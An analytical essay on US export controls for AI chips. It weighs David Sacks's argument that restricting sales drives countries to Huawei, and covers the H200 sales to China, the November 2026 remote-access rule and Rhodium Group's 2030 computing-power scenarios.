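Sacks's larger fear, that Huawei would be "everywhere", was far from coming true in December 2026. The largest foreign order with a known number of chips was the Egyptian bid, for 2,008, while Nvidia was expected to make 5.9 million chips that year. But Sacks was looking five years ahead when he spoke in Washington in June 2025, so his forecast runs until mid-2030.

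## The case for selling more American chips

Sacks's fear of seeing Huawei "everywhere" was part of an argument for selling more American chips abroad. He never laid it out step by step, but it rests on four premises:

- The American lead in AI chips is small.
- Export controls have not stopped China's progress.
- Countries that cannot get American chips will buy Huawei's.
- A country that adopts one supplier's technology tends to stay with it.

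Sacks concluded that the United States should sell chips freely to friendly countries while keeping its best ones out of China. Advocates of a harder line towards Beijing criticized his approach, but he saw it as a way to beat China. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he said in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

### Is the lead small?

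Judged by specifications, Huawei's best chip was two and a half to three years behind Nvidia's in June 2025, so Sacks somewhat understated the lead. He understated it far more if the lead includes production, because the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 will have about 26 times the total computing power of Huawei's.

A defender of Sacks can reply that few buyers need the best chip, and none needs the whole world's supply. A government that wants 2,000 chips to run finished models will ask whether Huawei's are good enough, what they cost and when they will arrive. A four-year lag in arithmetic speed may not stop it from buying them, especially if memory bandwidth matters more for its purposes. The premise therefore holds up better in a weaker form, which is that Huawei has a usable alternative for small and medium-sized orders. Huawei can't make enough chips to fill large ones.

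### Have the controls failed?

China has made progress in chips and AI models under the controls, but the controls were meant to slow it down, and they could have done so even if its chips improved every year. McGuire sees Huawei's difficulties as evidence that the controls are working. He thinks that, apart from computing power, China equals or surpasses the United States in everything AI needs, including data, talent, algorithms and electricity. That would make computing power the only advantage the United States has left to protect.

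Critics of the controls answer that they give China a reason to build its own industry, and that tightening them would only speed up its path to self-reliance. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, attributes this view to Jensen Huang and others in the technology industry. There is some evidence for it. Thousands of Chinese developers now work on Huawei's software, and many would have had little reason to if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

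It is much less clear that looser controls would reverse the process. When the United States offered China better chips in 2026, the Chinese government restricted imports of them. The government evidently wants a domestic chip industry whether or not American chips are for sale. The controls did not create that policy, though they may have made Chinese companies more willing to follow it.

### Would other countries turn to Huawei?

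Egypt considered a bid from Huawei in 2026 and Malaysia leaned towards its chips. Both cases show foreign interest in Huawei, but neither shows that American restrictions push countries towards it. The United States did not enforce a general licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia until November 2026, two months after reports that Malaysia favoured Huawei. Malaysia also wanted more control over its national data, which more American chips would not necessarily have provided.

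McGuire's main objection is that China has few chips to spare. In December 2025 he found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI data centre outside China. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he thought China was unlikely to send scarce chips abroad.

He illustrated the shortage with 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates. McGuire wrote that they had as much processing power as half of all the chips Huawei would make in 2025, even in his high case of 800,000. That seems too high. Measured by TPP, the metric in the export rules, the 35,000 chips have about a fifth of the processing power of 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, or two-fifths that of the 400,000 in his median case. Even if the share was only a fifth, Huawei could not have matched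 the sale without cutting deeply into its supplies to Chinese companies.

Sacks's supporters can reply that the shortage will eventually end and that Huawei can serve foreign customers from data centres in China, as it began to do in November. This is a reasonable worry about the early 2030s, but that timeline leaves the United States more time than Sacks suggested.

### Do countries stay with their first supplier?

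The best evidence for this premise is Nvidia's market position. Programmers have built on its CUDA software for almost two decades, and moving a large program to Huawei's Ascend chips can take specialists months. A country that trained its engineers on Ascend and built its data centres around Huawei's networking equipment would find it similarly hard to switch to Nvidia later.

But some companies have switched anyway. DeepSeek runs models on Huawei's Ascend chips after years of using Nvidia's, and Meituan trained a very large model on Chinese chips. Customers that rent computing power can switch more easily because they don't own the hardware. Supporters of the premise can fairly respond that Chinese companies switched under unusual pressure, since Nvidia's best chips were banned, and that they could get help from Huawei's engineers.

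If switching is so hard, however, most countries are already tied to Nvidia. It is then important not to drive them away, but they are also less likely to leave over a licensing delay. The difficulty of switching matters most in countries that still have hardly any AI data centres, where the first large order may determine what engineers learn to use.

### Does the argument need the two-year figure?

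The case for selling to friendly countries depends on whether Huawei has a usable product that it can deliver, not on whether it is two or four years behind. If Huawei were four years behind, Sacks could still argue that it would win customers abroad if its chips were good enough and the United States made its own hard to buy. If Huawei were ten years behind, foreign governments would have no real alternative, and the United States would lose money and goodwill by restricting sales, but probably not customers.

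The figure matters more for sales to China. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024. If China was two years behind, it would have had an equivalent by the end of 2026, and buying the H200 in late 2025 would have given it that capability at most a year early. Huawei's Ascend 960DT, the first of its chips to match the H200 in both arithmetic and bandwidth, is due in 2027. An old American chip is worth more to China if the real lag is longer, so Sacks's estimate, which was on the short side, makes sales look less risky.

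Quantity matters more than either figure, because a Chinese company that could buy a few H200-class chips from Huawei might still be unable to buy 100,000.

### The AI diffusion rule

Sacks's immediate target in June 2025 was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule would have set up a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced AI chips and put new controls on the weights of certain AI models. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

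How easily a company could build data centres abroad would have depended on where it was headquartered. According to JD Supra, companies from a list of favoured countries could apply for a "universal" authorization to receive controlled chips in most of the world without individual licences. Companies from most other countries could apply only for a "national" authorization. Companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could apply for neither. Exporters would also have had to notify the government before certain shipments with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 3.2 million or more, equivalent to only about 200 H100s.

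The rule's supporters were worried about a serious problem, since a chip sold to a friendly country can end up in China, or a Chinese company can rent it where it is. The worldwide system would have let the government track large shipments almost anywhere. But it would also have imposed paperwork and uncertainty on many buyers with no connection to China, and Sacks did not want to lose these customers.

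In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that the replacement was still largely undefined. So Sacks had won this argument about a month before the Bloomberg interview. Since the government never enforced the rule, we can't know whether it would have driven anyone to Huawei.

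Dropping it left some controls outside China in place. A requirement from November 2023 still applied to chips for any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips were going. The Commerce Department issued guidance confirming this on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The requirement did not cover a Singaporean or Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to Chinese customers, and the government did not close that gap until November.

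### From the H20 to the H200

In June 2025 Sacks spoke of selling to friendly countries, and within a month he was also defending sales to China. When the administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 there in July, he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). This was consistent with his earlier position that the leading American chip should not go to China, since the H20 had only about a fifth of the processing power of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

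The H200 was harder to describe as obsolete. When Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow its sale, it was one generation old but still better than anything Huawei made. McGuire calculated that it had nine times the processing power that the export controls otherwise allowed. Bloomberg Government described the aim as challenging Huawei in its home market, and Sacks backed it. Four days after the announcement, he was no longer sure it would work. Citing news reports, he said that China had figured out the American strategy and was "rejecting our chips" in favour of its own.

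The administration loosened its rules anyway. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. To qualify for this review, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 falls within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4.8 terabytes per second, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

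Sellers also had to show that the exports would not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples of the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. Total shipments of any model to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Chips imported into the United States on their way to China were subject to a 25 percent tariff.

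### What reached China in 2026

For months, hardly any of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. In mid-July the United States was licensing more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent took the first deliveries in August, Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

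By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which approved imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Many were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. Nvidia did not expect the opening to last, and *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late August the company still forecast no data-centre revenue from China.

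The forecast was too pessimistic for the three months to 25 October, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The company's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

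The sales made up 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Before the controls, China had provided 20 to 25 percent of the company's revenue, according to McGuire.

The number of chips the money bought is less certain. At $30,000 to $50,000 per H200, it would have bought between 48,000 and 80,000. That roughly fits a Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. It is harder to reconcile with another Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. At the same prices, those would be worth $18 billion to $30 billion, many times what Nvidia recorded. Either the 600,000 figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales.

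### Three million H200s

McGuire objected to the H200 decision because of the number of chips China could buy. He assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, and calculated that they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. This holds even with his high estimates for Huawei. His high estimate for 2027 is four million Ascend 950s, equivalent to about two million H100s, while three million H200s would have the same arithmetic speed as three million H100s.

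He also pointed out that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided that many chips equally, each would get 750,000 in the first year. A company that put all of its chips in one place would have a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating, xAI's in Memphis. Chinese companies might also use the extra supply to build data centres abroad. In that case, selling chips to China could create the foreign competition that Sacks wanted to prevent.

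The weak point is the figure of three million H200s for China. McGuire wrote before the January rule, which limited Chinese sales of a chip to half of its American sales. To sell three million H200s in China under that rule, Nvidia would have had to ship six million in the United States. By the production figures McGuire cites, it made only about three million Hopper chips of all kinds, for all countries, in 2024 and 2025 together. The licences also allowed far fewer than three million, since ten companies with 100,000 chips each would get one million.

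McGuire exaggerated the likely scale, but not the basic problem. Even one million would have more than doubled China's supply from the two companies, because Huawei's entire 2026 production is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s.

Supporters of the sales reply that China is easier to influence if it relies on American chips than if it makes its own. Rhodium Group describes this as a bet that China's dependence will give the United States strategic leverage. Chinese companies that keep using CUDA don't help improve Huawei's software, and Huawei can't use the money they pay Nvidia to develop its next chip.

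This reply is weak because Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. As long as that is true, an H200 sold to Alibaba does not take a sale from Huawei, and China ends up with more chips. American competition could still hold down Huawei's prices, which rose sharply in 2026, and slow the move to Huawei's software. But these effects would probably take years to weaken Huawei, while Chinese AI companies could use the extra computing power right away.

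Beijing's behaviour also counts against both sides to some extent. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But after the US offered the much better H200, Beijing let in only a small number. It seems to have wanted enough for its leading AI companies without letting Nvidia win back the market. If so, Beijing agreed with Sacks that sales to China would hurt Huawei, and it was able to limit those sales.

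### Who sells the most AI chips in China?

In September 2026 Huawei claimed that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. If true, this is a change from 2025, when Chinese companies supplied nearly half of the AI chips sold in China, by IDC's count, and Huawei made about half of those. Foreign suppliers, mainly Nvidia, sold the rest, which was about twice Huawei's total or more.

The claim is easy to believe for 2026 if it refers to official sales. Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million chips, most of them in China, while Nvidia's licensed sales were probably below 100,000. The claim is less certain if it refers to all the chips Chinese companies use, because they also rent many Nvidia chips abroad and obtain others through smuggling. The average Nvidia chip is also far more powerful than Huawei's Ascend, so Nvidia may well still supply more of their computing power.

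Supporters of more sales can cite Huawei's claim as proof that the controls gave it a huge protected market, whose profits will pay for better chips. Supporters of the controls can reply that Huawei led a market from which its strongest competitor was largely shut out, and still could not meet demand. Both descriptions are accurate. The claim doesn't show that Chinese customers prefer Ascend, because most of them could not freely choose between Ascend and the competitor's chips.

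### The November 2026 rule

The success of Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained largely on rented Nvidia chips, drew attention to this legal route round the controls. By August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The resulting rule took effect on 19 November. Although it is a Commerce Department rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.)

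The licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies applies only if they provide "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP (total processing performance) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has bought the chips.

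A Chinese company could run a model for many users on 760 H100s, but it would struggle to train a leading one. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need about a year to match the computing that Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0, and more than two years to match that used for Kimi K3. The company could rent chips in several unconnected data centres, but training one model across them is hard.

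Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos people see online, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The restriction therefore does not affect a large business for companies such as ByteDance, but the government will have to check whether chips rented for recommendations are actually used for that purpose.

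The same document formally abolished the diffusion rule, which the government had stopped defending 18 months earlier. But its licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries brought back a small part of the idea behind the rule. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials. The government also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and tighter export controls.

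Sacks had objected to a system that covered every GPU sale in the world. The new system is much narrower, and its exemption for American owners favours the companies he wanted to help. But it makes selling chips to friendly countries harder, and this time the government is enforcing the rules, so it is a better test of his prediction about Huawei than anything that happened in 2025. If he was right, local companies in those five countries should start to buy more Ascend chips once Huawei has some to spare.

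The rule had considerable early effects. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean news report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks paused loans for related projects. Some of this may be temporary, because the rule requires licences for these sales but does not ban them. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the Commerce Department could still change it.

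### The bills before Congress

A future administration could withdraw the November rule, much as the Trump administration withdrew Biden's. Congress could make part of the rule more durable. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. Lawler argued that controls on physical exports still let China "access our tech through the cloud".

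ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes other measures that the Senate is considering. One would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, which could have delayed or blocked the H200 sales. Another would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips to keep them from reaching unauthorized places. A third would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

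Restrictions on Dutch and Japanese equipment could do the most to preserve the American lead in chips themselves, because they would affect how many chips SMIC can make and how good those chips are. Remote-access rules limit what Chinese AI companies can rent, but they don't stop Huawei from improving its products. The equipment restrictions would also strain relations with some of the friendly countries Sacks wanted to keep close.

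Trump has not taken a side. He acknowledged the tension between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation, and said, "I understand both sides of it." The rule came out the day he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

### Two policies and their likely results

For each of two policies, Rhodium Group estimated how the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 would compare with the total available to Chinese companies. Under the first, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under the second, the administration and Congress enforce strict controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

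| Policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 times as much in the US | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

These ratios are smaller than the 26-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production because they cover all chips in use, including American chips in Chinese hands. The difference between the policies would appear before 2030, as Rhodium expects strict controls to double the 2027 gap from six-fold to twelve-fold.

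Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns, but the comparison assumes that American policy does not affect how fast Chinese production grows. Huang's side thinks it does. In the best case for that view, selling computing power keeps Chinese production weak and strict controls make it strong. The United States would then have five times as much computing power as China under either policy, and selling would also bring in revenue. If strict controls increase Chinese production by any less than that, they produce the larger lead.

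The value of the American lead in 2030 matters as well as its size. Rhodium thinks the dispute depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If models could soon design their successors without human help, a lead of a year or two in computing might be decisive, and the United States would have good reason to give up revenue to protect it. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls take this view. Anthropic also argues that the United States can reasonably slow its own development for safety only if China slows too. If the effects of self-improvement build up gradually, as Huang expects, a temporary lead is worth less, and keeping customers matters more.

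Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. It thinks either policy requires the government to first stop chip smuggling and unregulated chip rentals. An American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer when relations worsen, but this gives the United States little leverage if the customer can get the same chips elsewhere.
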